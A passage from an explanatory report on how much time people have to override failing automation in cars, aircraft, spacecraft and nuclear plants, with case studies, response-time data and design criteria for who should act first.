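The reconstructed times depend on the assumptions used. Both BlueCruise figures are based on cars that could brake at 8 m/s². At 6 m/s², the San Antonio driver would still have had about nine seconds, but the time in Philadelphia would fall from 3 seconds to 2.4. The three unknown times are all from emergencies that the crews survived. None of the crews reached the point where recovery became impossible, so it is hard to know how close they were to it.

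More time did not reliably lead to a better outcome. The Air France crew had about twenty times as long as the San Antonio driver, yet neither made the right correction. The F-16 pilot was unconscious but survived because he didn't need to do anything.

### Why the times differ

The distance to the nearest obstacle accounts for much of the difference between driving and cruising in an airliner. A car following another by two seconds at 100 km/h has 56 m of clear road, while an airliner at 35,000 ft has more than 10 km of air beneath it. Other traffic matters too. Young, Stanton and Harris point out in *Driving automation* that air traffic controllers carefully manage how aircraft interact, whereas drivers meet other road users in unplanned ways. A spacecraft in orbit has no ground to hit within minutes, but a space station 200 m ahead can be the nearest obstacle.

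A fast failure leaves people less time to respond but is usually easier to notice. With a slow failure, they may spend most of the extra time unaware of the problem. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes an experiment by Beringer and Harris (1997), who gave private and other non-airline pilots four autopilot failures in a simulator. The easiest to detect was a roll at 6° per second, which would tilt an aircraft by 60° in ten seconds. The hardest to diagnose was a pitch change of 0.2° per second, or 2° in ten seconds.

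In the same experiment, pilots took an average of 10.5 seconds to begin responding to a runaway trim motor, close to the delay on the three 737 MAX flights. Pulling the circuit breaker, the only complete fix, took an average of 35 seconds and ranged from 5 to 110 seconds.

The domains also differ in how easily a vehicle can reach a fallback state. A car braking hard from 100 km/h stops in about 3.5 seconds. An airliner has to reach a runway, so its crew must manage the failure while planning a landing. Chandra and colleagues examined 20 voluntary incident reports and found that pilots had difficulty deciding when to stop troubleshooting and prepare to divert. They also describe an in-flight fire that left a crew 18 minutes to prepare for an emergency landing. The crew correctly carried out the memorised steps of the first checklist, but then relied on memory instead of consulting the checklists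 for an emergency descent and an evacuation. Someone also chose the checklist branch for flights that did not need to descend, without consulting the captain. This left the aircraft unprepared for depressurisation, which delayed the evacuation.

Spacecraft can be at either extreme in how soon they can reach a fallback state. A capsule in a stable orbit may already be in one, while a lander falling towards Mars has none until it reaches the ground.

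Professional crews have more training and more people to help them than drivers do. A driver may have only an owner's manual, while airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators. Even so, in a 2005 study by Au, cited by Chandra and colleagues, 16 airline pilots had trouble identifying the cause of emergencies and choosing the correct procedure. They talked through the emergencies in front of a cockpit poster, without revising them beforehand. Airline pilots typically studied these procedures only before a check every 6 or 12 months, whereas the military pilots in a 1979 study reviewed theirs at least three times a month.

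Training helps most when a failure has clear symptoms and a known response, such as a rejected take-off. If the symptoms are misleading or several things fail together, the crew may have to work out their own response. Chandra and colleagues concluded from five accidents that experienced crews made well-timed, effective decisions, but that time pressure and high workload could worsen responses. They call these observations somewhat speculative.

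A second supervisor helps only to the extent that the two people make different mistakes. Suppose each of two pilots has a 10% chance of misunderstanding a failure. If their mistakes are independent, both will misunderstand it 1% of the time. But if half of each pilot's risk comes from a false display that misleads both, both will misunderstand it about 5% of the time. Air France 447 had three pilots in the cockpit by the end, all relying on the same confusing instruments. The controllers who helped Apollo 11 within 27 seconds were more useful because they had a list of alarms that the crew lacked.

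### Do aircraft give minutes and cars seconds?

Drivers have much less time to respond than airline pilots, according to Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits*, written after the fatal Tesla crash in Williston. Stephen Casner, a NASA research psychologist, says in the article, "When something pops up in front of your car, you have one second." An airliner is eight miles up, he says, and the article adds that a pilot usually has several minutes, along with checklists and other crew members.

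His description fits a typical failure at cruising altitude, but not every failure in an airliner. The crew of Air France 447 had minutes to respond, although they did not use them successfully. In contrast, an uncorrected MCAS fault could make the control column useless in about 25 seconds, and the crew of Qantas 72 had only a second or two to prevent injuries.

In many driving emergencies, the driver has more than one second to act, and the San Antonio driver had nearly ten. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) provides broader evidence from recordings of people taking over from Level 2 systems on real roads. The study measures time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. The median minimum time to collision was 12.8 seconds in the five seconds before the automation disengaged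 and 8.7 seconds in the five seconds after.

The worst cases were much closer to Casner's figure. In a separate review of 749 safety-critical takeovers, Wang and Zhou found 323 in which the car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In those cases, the lowest time to collision after takeover had a median of 2.5 seconds and was below 2 seconds 40% of the time. The driver also needs part of that time to brake, so one second reasonably describes a severe emergency, though not every failure a driver has to correct.

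### Phase can matter more than the vehicle

An airliner 200 ft above a runway and descending normally at 700 ft per minute has about 17 seconds before it touches down. If a fault increases the rate of descent to 2,000 ft per minute, the airliner has six seconds, about the same as the car approaching the lorry. Its pilots may be better trained than the driver, but they no longer have the extra time that height would give them.

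FAA guidance for flight tests reflects this difference, as Chandra and colleagues explain. When an autopilot malfunctions in climb, cruise or descent, the guidance allows pilots three seconds to react, the same figure behind Boeing's assumption for the 737 MAX. It allows one second on approach and from shortly after lift-off until the flaps are up, on the grounds that pilots should be watching the automation closely during those phases. This may be reasonable, but a shorter allowance does not by itself make pilots react faster.

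Near the ground, a pilot must pull up sharply enough as well as react quickly. In a 1986 study by the Flight Safety Foundation, pilots responded to ground-proximity alerts within about five seconds, but in many cases they raised the nose too slowly and too little to clear the terrain.

An aircraft also loses an easy fallback during take-off, which is to stop on the runway. Early in the run, the crew can stop by closing the throttles, braking and raising the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift. At 130 knots, each second of delay uses another 67 m of runway. If something fails once too little runway remains to stop, the crew normally has to take off and come back to land.

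A driver can have time to respond, as a pilot does in cruise, when the failure is slow and the road is empty. A car drifting sideways at 0.1 m/s would take 40 seconds to cross 4 m of spare lane and hard shoulder, longer than the 25 seconds in the MCAS example. The time available varies even more in spaceflight. The Soyuz escape system acted within about five seconds of a launch failure, while Starliner's controllers had more than an hour to recover its thrusters near the station.

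The phase therefore strongly affects the time available, but the domain still affects how quickly people respond. Two pilots on approach have usually prepared for the landing and are watching their instruments, whereas a driver may come upon a stopped car unprepared, after an uneventful half hour.

### Counting the overrides that worked

Most of the cases in the table became known because something went badly wrong. Accident reports are good evidence of how an override can fail, but not of how often it fails. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) criticize aviation safety research on the same grounds in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*. They note that analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, and that people have used this figure to argue for reducing the human role. Without data on what people do in routine successful flights, the figure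 does not show whether removing people would make flying safer.

The best evidence from normal flights comes from audits in which trained observers record what happens in the cockpit. In 2013 a working group of the FAA and the aviation industry used combined results from 9,155 audited flights. Chandra and colleagues reported that malfunctions were a threat to managing the flight path on 20% of normal flights. Audits are better than voluntary reports for estimating how common a problem is, because pilots don't report every event. But crews may fly more carefully when someone is watching, and most of these malfunctions were probably minor.

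A NASA team used the 20% figure in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in a pilots' union magazine. The team estimated that pilots intervened to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for each accident to which human error contributed. The article does not show the full calculation, but this one gives the same result:

**629,000 safe flights per accident × 20% ÷ 80% ≈ 157,000**

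The calculation counts every flight with a malfunction as one that the pilots kept safe. Cleared to Dream, which uses the 20% figure to argue against reducing the number of pilots, says these malfunctions rarely lead to anything more than a maintenance report. It credits the pilots for this, but many of the malfunctions might not have caused an accident even if the pilots had done nothing. The next table shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Its last column gives the accidents prevented as a share of those prevented plus those that happened.

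| Share of malfunctions that would have caused an accident without the pilots | Accidents prevented for each one that happened | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 157,000 | 99.999% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 | 99.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 | 61% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Even the last column is only a rough guide, because some accidents caused by human error did not begin with a malfunction. That column also covers all kinds of malfunctions, so it cannot show how often pilots successfully override automation.

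Other samples of pilots give very different results. Burian and Barshi (2003) studied 107 voluntary reports of abnormal events and emergencies, and found that crews had handled the situation well in only 25. Pilots whose flights are uneventful have little reason to file a report, so the sample almost certainly understates how well crews perform. Roelen and Wever (2005) examined 476 accidents from 1990 to 2000, focusing on system failures. They judged the crew's response inappropriate in 25% of cases involving the oldest aircraft and 4% involving the newest. But they treated the manufacturer's procedure as correct even when the airline had told its pilots to do something else. Chandra and colleagues describe both studies.

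For cars, Wang and Zhou recorded 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers and kept 6,206 for their main analysis after removing cases such as planned turns and lane changes. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged in 65.6% of cases. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, probably because pressing the brake often switches the automation off. Still, the order suggests that drivers often acted without waiting for the automation to disengage.

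Danger often kept increasing after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. It then took a median of 2.1 seconds for the time to collision to return to its earlier level or for the car to stop closing. Wang and Zhou estimate that about three-quarters of the conflicts resolved this way within five seconds. The rest did not necessarily end in collisions, because the car could keep closing slowly without hitting anything.

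These figures show that drivers regularly intervene and that many conflicts soon ease, but they don't give a success rate. Some drivers contributed far more recordings than others, and the cars used or carried openpilot, an add-on driving system whose users may be unusually interested in automation. The researchers also cannot tell what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Most importantly, an event enters the dataset only if the automation disengages, so a driver who looks away, fails to notice a hazard and avoids it by luck may leave no record.

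## Designing automation that a person supervises

Nobody knows how often people step in successfully when automation fails, but a designer can still check, for each failure, whether even a slow supervisor would act before it is too late to recover. If not, the machine has to act without waiting for the supervisor.

### Deciding who acts first

The designer first lists the possible failures, including silent ones, and every alarm each would set off. Boeing's tests of MCAS left those alarms out. The designer then works out how much time a person would have to intervene in the worst phase of use. For an airliner, that may be the minute after take-off. For a car, it is probably driving on an unlit road at the highest speed the automation allows.

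The next step is to measure how long ordinary supervisors take to respond when they don't know a failure is coming. Volunteers respond faster once they have experienced an alarm, so each participant provides only one realistic measurement.

How much of the slow tail has to fit into the time available depends on how often the failure occurs:

**acceptable share of late responses = acceptable accident rate ÷ failure rate**

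Suppose a car meets a situation it cannot handle once every million kilometres, and its designer accepts one collision from this cause every 100 million. At most 1% of drivers may then respond too late. In the illustrative distribution used earlier, where the median response time is 3 seconds, 99% of drivers respond within 9.6 seconds, so the car must give them at least that long. If such situations were ten times rarer, 10% of drivers could be late and 5.7 seconds would be enough. But drivers would probably pay less attention to a more reliable car, which would cancel some of the gain.

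To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drivers respond late, researchers need to test about 300 drivers and see no late responses. Most takeover experiments have far fewer participants.

The designer can then assign the first action.

| Result of the comparison | Who acts first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Slow supervisors would be too late | The machine | Auto GCAS, or a launch escape system |
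| Nearly everyone would respond in time to a clear signal, and the right action is simple | The person, on request | A Level 3 car nearing the end of its motorway |
| There is time to find the cause, and a wrong guess could do harm | The person, after diagnosis | A space probe in safe mode |

A single failure may need an automatic response first and a human one later. The redesigned MCAS, for example, automatically limits the stabiliser's movement and leaves the crew to diagnose the failure.

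Finally, the designer has to check that the action will still work at the end of the time allowed. A pilot who has 30 seconds to start turning a trim wheel gains nothing if the wheel is too stiff to turn by then.

### An obstacle 150 metres ahead

Suppose a car travelling at 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) first detects an obstacle at 150 m and alerts the driver at once, and its brakes can slow it at 8 m/s². The formula used for the Philadelphia crash gives 150 ÷ 33.3 − 33.3 ÷ 16, or about 2.4 seconds, before the driver must brake.

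| Speed | Time available | Drivers who brake in time |
|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h | 2.4 s | 33% |
| 100 km/h | 3.7 s | 66% |
| 80 km/h | 5.4 s | 88% |
| 60 km/h | 8.0 s | 97% |

Fewer than 99% of drivers can brake in time at any of these four speeds. To reach 99%, the car would have to slow to about 51 km/h, or detect the obstacle from about 390 m away at 120 km/h. To meet the 1% target, the machine therefore has to act first at all four speeds.

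Driving more slowly still helps a great deal, and it adds little time over a short stretch. Ten kilometres of roadworks take 7.5 minutes at 80 km/h instead of 5 minutes at 120 km/h. Over a whole motorway journey the delay adds up, and some drivers would switch the automation off to avoid it.

Having the car brake gently while the driver responds helps about as much. If the car slows at 3 m/s² from the moment of detection, a driver at 120 km/h has 5.0 seconds to start braking fully, and 85% of drivers do so in time instead of 33%. If the driver never responds, the car hits the obstacle at 52 km/h. At 4 m/s², half of full braking, the car stops by itself after 139 m, before reaching the obstacle.

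The drawback is false braking, which led both Ford and Xiaomi to restrict what their cars would brake for. Gentle braking makes a false alarm less dangerous, though. One second of braking at 3 m/s² slows the car by 11 km/h, which the driver behind can handle more easily than an emergency stop. A car could therefore brake gently when a detection is uncertain and harder as it becomes more certain. If the sensors miss the obstacle, the driver has to notice it unaided and will probably take longer than assumed in the table.

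Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets that earlier experiments had recommended for takeover requests with the takeover times measured in those experiments. The average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left an average buffer of another 6.0 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 288 m in the total of 8.65 seconds, nearly twice the detection distance in this example. Braking takes up about 2.1 of those seconds, and in the illustrative distribution about 6% of drivers would still be late.

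An adaptive budget also depends on predicting the individual driver's takeover time, which is difficult. Liang and colleagues regard traffic conditions and data from steering-wheel and pedal sensors as well-tested inputs. Eye-tracking data can strongly predict a delay, but poor light or an obstruction can prevent the cameras from following the driver's eyes. Data from heart-rate monitors and similar devices are even noisier. The buffer has to include enough time for the manoeuvre and for errors in the prediction.

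### The nuclear industry's rule

Decades before cars could steer themselves, designers of nuclear power plants had to decide when they could rely on a person to act in time. A plant's safety analysis covers a set of accidents that the plant must withstand, such as a broken cooling pipe. In that analysis, designers may rely on an operator's action only if the operator would have enough time to perform it.

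In the United States, *Criteria for safety-related operator actions* gave guidance in 1976 on when a nuclear plant could rely on its operators. *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, a 1984 standard from ANSI and the American Nuclear Society (ANS), requires designers to automate any action that does not meet the time requirements, or to change the plant. The current edition, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track the time limits. ANS reaffirmed it in October 2024.

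The best-known form of the rule is a fixed period during which the design must not depend on human action. In Germany this period has long been 30 minutes. Operators may act sooner, but the plant has to stay safe if they don't.

A time limit needs a clear starting point. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) holds a reviewer's January 2008 comments on a draft about manual actions that used limits of 15 and 30 minutes. The reviewer asked, "Less than 30 minutes from what?" and wanted to know whether the clock started with the event or with its detection. If a fault goes unnoticed for ten minutes, a 30-minute limit counted from the event leaves operators only 20. A car maker that counts the time available to the driver from the takeover request can also hide slow detection.

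For actions that operators take after a fire, the NRC asks whether the action is feasible and whether it is reliable. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, but reliable only if crews can be expected to do so consistently. Boeing's simulator test showed that a four-second response was feasible, but not that it was reliable.

The rule suits a reactor because automatic systems can shut it down within seconds and then keep it cool for a long time without help. A similar rule could work for a car that can stop safely, but usually not for an airliner.

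Waiting also does not guarantee that the operators will then act correctly. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically, but operators misread the amount of water in the reactor and cut the cooling back. Part of the core melted. Keeping people out of the first minutes also requires building and testing more automatic equipment, some of which will start when nothing is wrong.

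### Autoland: a fallback that needs no pilot

Small aircraft often have only one pilot, and until recently a passenger could do little if that pilot collapsed. Garmin's Autoland, first certified in May 2020, can fly the aircraft to a runway and land it. Someone on board can start it by pressing a button, and it starts by itself if the cabin loses pressure or the pilot has not touched the controls for a certain time.

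Garmin Autoland's first reported use in an emergency came on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 ft after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Without oxygen, a person at that height can act usefully for only a few minutes. The two pilots put on their masks, and Autoland engaged automatically. It chose an airport near Denver, flew there, lowered the flaps and landing gear, landed, braked to a stop and shut down the engines.

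The pilots were conscious throughout and could have taken over from Autoland. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* confirms that a pilot can switch the system off after it engages. The crew left it on because they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. They watched it fly and were ready to take control if it malfunctioned.

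The landing shows that Autoland can complete the whole task in bad conditions. It is weaker evidence for how the system performs when nobody on board can correct a mistake, which is the situation it is mainly meant for. In October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but this landing was still its only recorded activation in real use (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

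Autoland's synthetic voice wrongly announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio, along with a landing in 19 minutes, while another pilot heard one of the crew report the loss of pressure through an oxygen mask. The controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. The confusion did no harm, but a message limited to what the system could verify, such as "automatic landing in progress", would not have misled anyone.

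The fallback also affected other people. The King Air was expected to stop on the runway, so the controller told another pilot that the airport was closed, with no known reopening time. This disruption was minor compared with saving two lives, but it would matter more if false activations became common.

### Handing over part of the task

The aircraft's operator called Autoland's function "binary (all-or-nothing)". The crew could either leave the system in charge of everything or take back full control while flying in cloud and wearing oxygen masks. A design that let them choose the airport and speak to the controller while the automation kept flying would have suited them better.

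Air France 447 crashed partly because its crew had to take over the whole task of flying at once. An automatic mode that held pitch and thrust steady for the first minute, without using airspeed readings, would have given them time to find the right procedure.

A drawback of partial handovers is that the person has to know which tasks the machine is still doing. According to de Winter and colleagues, mode errors are more likely when automation has many modes and can switch between them by itself. Drivers already have difficulty telling which of a car's subsystems are active. A driver who takes the wheel in an emergency and finds the car still braking may welcome the help or think the brakes have jammed.

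It therefore helps to keep the partial states few and easy to feel. Braking that continues until the driver presses a pedal is a good candidate, because the driver can feel it without looking at a screen. The kind of stabilisation Armstrong had when landing on the Moon is another, because it works the same way whatever the pilot does.

### Driverless cars and the person far away

Driverless taxis have no driver to take over, but their operators employ people who help from a distance. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's remote staff answer questions the cars send, rather than watching the cars continuously, and that a car may use or reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these staff were on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43.

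The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that these workers do not steer or drive the cars, and that only a US-based team could move a stopped vehicle. This limited role fits human response times, since even with an instant connection a remote person would be too slow to brake for a child who runs into the road. A message typically takes 150 milliseconds each way between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre abroad. At 50 km/h the car travels 4 to 7 m during the round trip, and another 42 m if the person takes three seconds to respond.

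In a collision in Santa Monica, California, the car had to react alone. According to the NTSB, it was travelling at 17 mph when it braked and struck a student, who reported minor injuries. A remote agent then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, focuses more on the delay. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and gives average one-way delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds. But the research concerns a person who steers the car remotely, which most of these companies do not allow. Tesla is the exception, and its staff can drive a car remotely only at up to 10 mph. At that speed the car travels 4.5 m during each second of delay, rather than 14 m.

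All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can judge how much the cars depend on advice or whether there are enough agents. If a tenth of Waymo's fleet needed help at once, each agent would have about four cars waiting. Cars that cannot reach an agent are often designed to pull over, so the main result would be delay, provided they can find a safe place to stop.

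Advice can also make a safe situation worse. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a remote agent a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. There was no crash, according to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

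The car had already reached a fallback state, so the agent had time to look again. Markey's office asks whether the agent held a US driving licence, but the NTSB says the agent was in Michigan, and the agents without US licences work abroad. It is unclear why the agent was wrong. A stricter design would make it harder to leave a safe state than to enter one. It could require a second agent to agree, or make the car wait until its own sensors no longer detected the stop arms.

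Waiting can also cause harm, often to people outside the car, so stopping is a good fallback only if someone can move the car when it is in the way. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency services, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Some had blocked ambulances and firefighters. The agency has since opened a public consultation that covers remote assistance. California will fine companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026).

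### Overrides that the machine resists

An override can fail because the automation works against it. In 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya in Japan when the first officer accidentally selected go-around, the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew later engaged the autopilot with that mode still active. They pushed the control column forward to descend, while the autopilot tilted the stabiliser to climb. A stall-protection function then added full thrust, which raised the nose further. According to Young and colleagues, the aircraft slowed to about 70 knots, stalled and crashed, killing 264 of the 271 people on board.

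The autopilot should have disconnected when the pilots pushed on the controls. But an override that is too easy to trigger also causes accidents. A driver who nudges the wheel by mistake may switch off the automated steering without noticing. The designer has to decide whether a failed override or an accidental one is more dangerous, and then either make the override easy or, as with Auto GCAS, require a deliberate action.

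### Hard and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing have long disagreed about whether a pilot should be able to exceed the limits that the computers set. Young and colleagues call the Airbus approach hard protection. Airbus computers prevent a stall, and they normally stop a pilot from pulling more than 2.5 g, even in an emergency. Boeing chose soft protection for its 777. A pilot who approaches a limit has to pull harder than usual, but can go past it.

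Airbus defends its design by pointing to moments when a pilot has no time to be precise. If a collision warning sounds and a frightened pilot pulls the stick all the way back, an Airbus adds the thrust it needs to avoid a stall and climbs as steeply as it safely can. The pilot can respond faster because a crude action produces the best available manoeuvre.

Boeing's case rests on situations that the designers did not foresee. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine and fell more than 30,000 ft before the crew regained control. The recovery damaged the aircraft but injured only a few people. Young and colleagues argue that hard limits would have blocked the control inputs that saved the aircraft, but concede that such limits might have prevented the dive.

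Hard limits have also stopped a crew from taking sensible action. In 2001, an A320's protection system prevented its crew from breaking off an approach to Bilbao in turbulence, and the aircraft landed heavily. Nobody died, but the aircraft was beyond repair.

To compare the two approaches, Young and colleagues counted the accidents that destroyed modern Airbus and Boeing aircraft over 20 years. They classed six of the 12 Airbus accidents and three of the 13 Boeing accidents as related to automation. They admit that the count is coarse and does not allow for how many aircraft each company had in service or how often they flew. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this unfavourable to Airbus about 16% of the time. At least three of the six Airbus accidents involved the mode the automation was in, which has little to do with hard limits. The count is therefore very weak evidence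 against hard limits.

Later accidents complicate the case for both hard and soft limits. The Airbus protection caused the upset on Qantas 72 and was unavailable on Air France 447 when the pilots needed it. Boeing favours soft limits, but its MCAS kept reactivating after pilots had countered it, which made it much harder to override than it appeared.

A hard limit makes the most sense when harm comes faster than a person can judge the situation, people almost never have a good reason to exceed the limit, and several independent sensors agree. Automatic emergency braking in a car often meets the first two conditions. If the sensors could be wrong or the person has time to think, a soft limit is safer because the person can correct the machine.

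Speed limiters in cars show the difference. A hard limit of 45 mph in the Philadelphia work zone would have more than doubled the time available to the Ford driver. But if a camera misread a sign on a clear motorway and held the car to 30 mph, faster traffic could run into it. A limiter that gives way to a firm push on the accelerator lets the driver avoid that danger. It would still stop most people from speeding by accident, though not someone determined to speed.

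### Keeping people in practice

A person who has to take the first action must stay able to perform it. De Winter and colleagues describe a 1958 experiment in which people learned to hold a model aeroplane level while disturbances pushed it off course. When they tried again one or two years later, they did worse for the first 15 minutes than they had at the end of their training. They had kept most of the skill, but a person taking over in an emergency does not have 15 minutes to warm up.

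Other research suggests that people forget step-by-step procedures more readily than continuous skills such as steering. A driver who has used automation for years can probably still keep a car in its lane. A pilot is more likely to forget which switch to use first, and the order of the switches mattered on the 737 MAX. Practice should therefore concentrate on recognising failures and carrying out procedures, and be varied enough that the pilot cannot predict what is coming.

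Proving that automation itself erodes skill is harder. According to de Winter and colleagues, the evidence so far is correlational. A proper test would need one group to give up automation for a long time while another kept using it, and few pilots or drivers would agree to that.

Car owners don't train in simulators, but a car could ask its driver to take over now and then on a clear, empty road, when a slow response would do no harm. In experiments, drivers responded about a second faster to their second takeover request, so even one rehearsal might help. But if the car did this too often, drivers would learn that a takeover request seldom matters.
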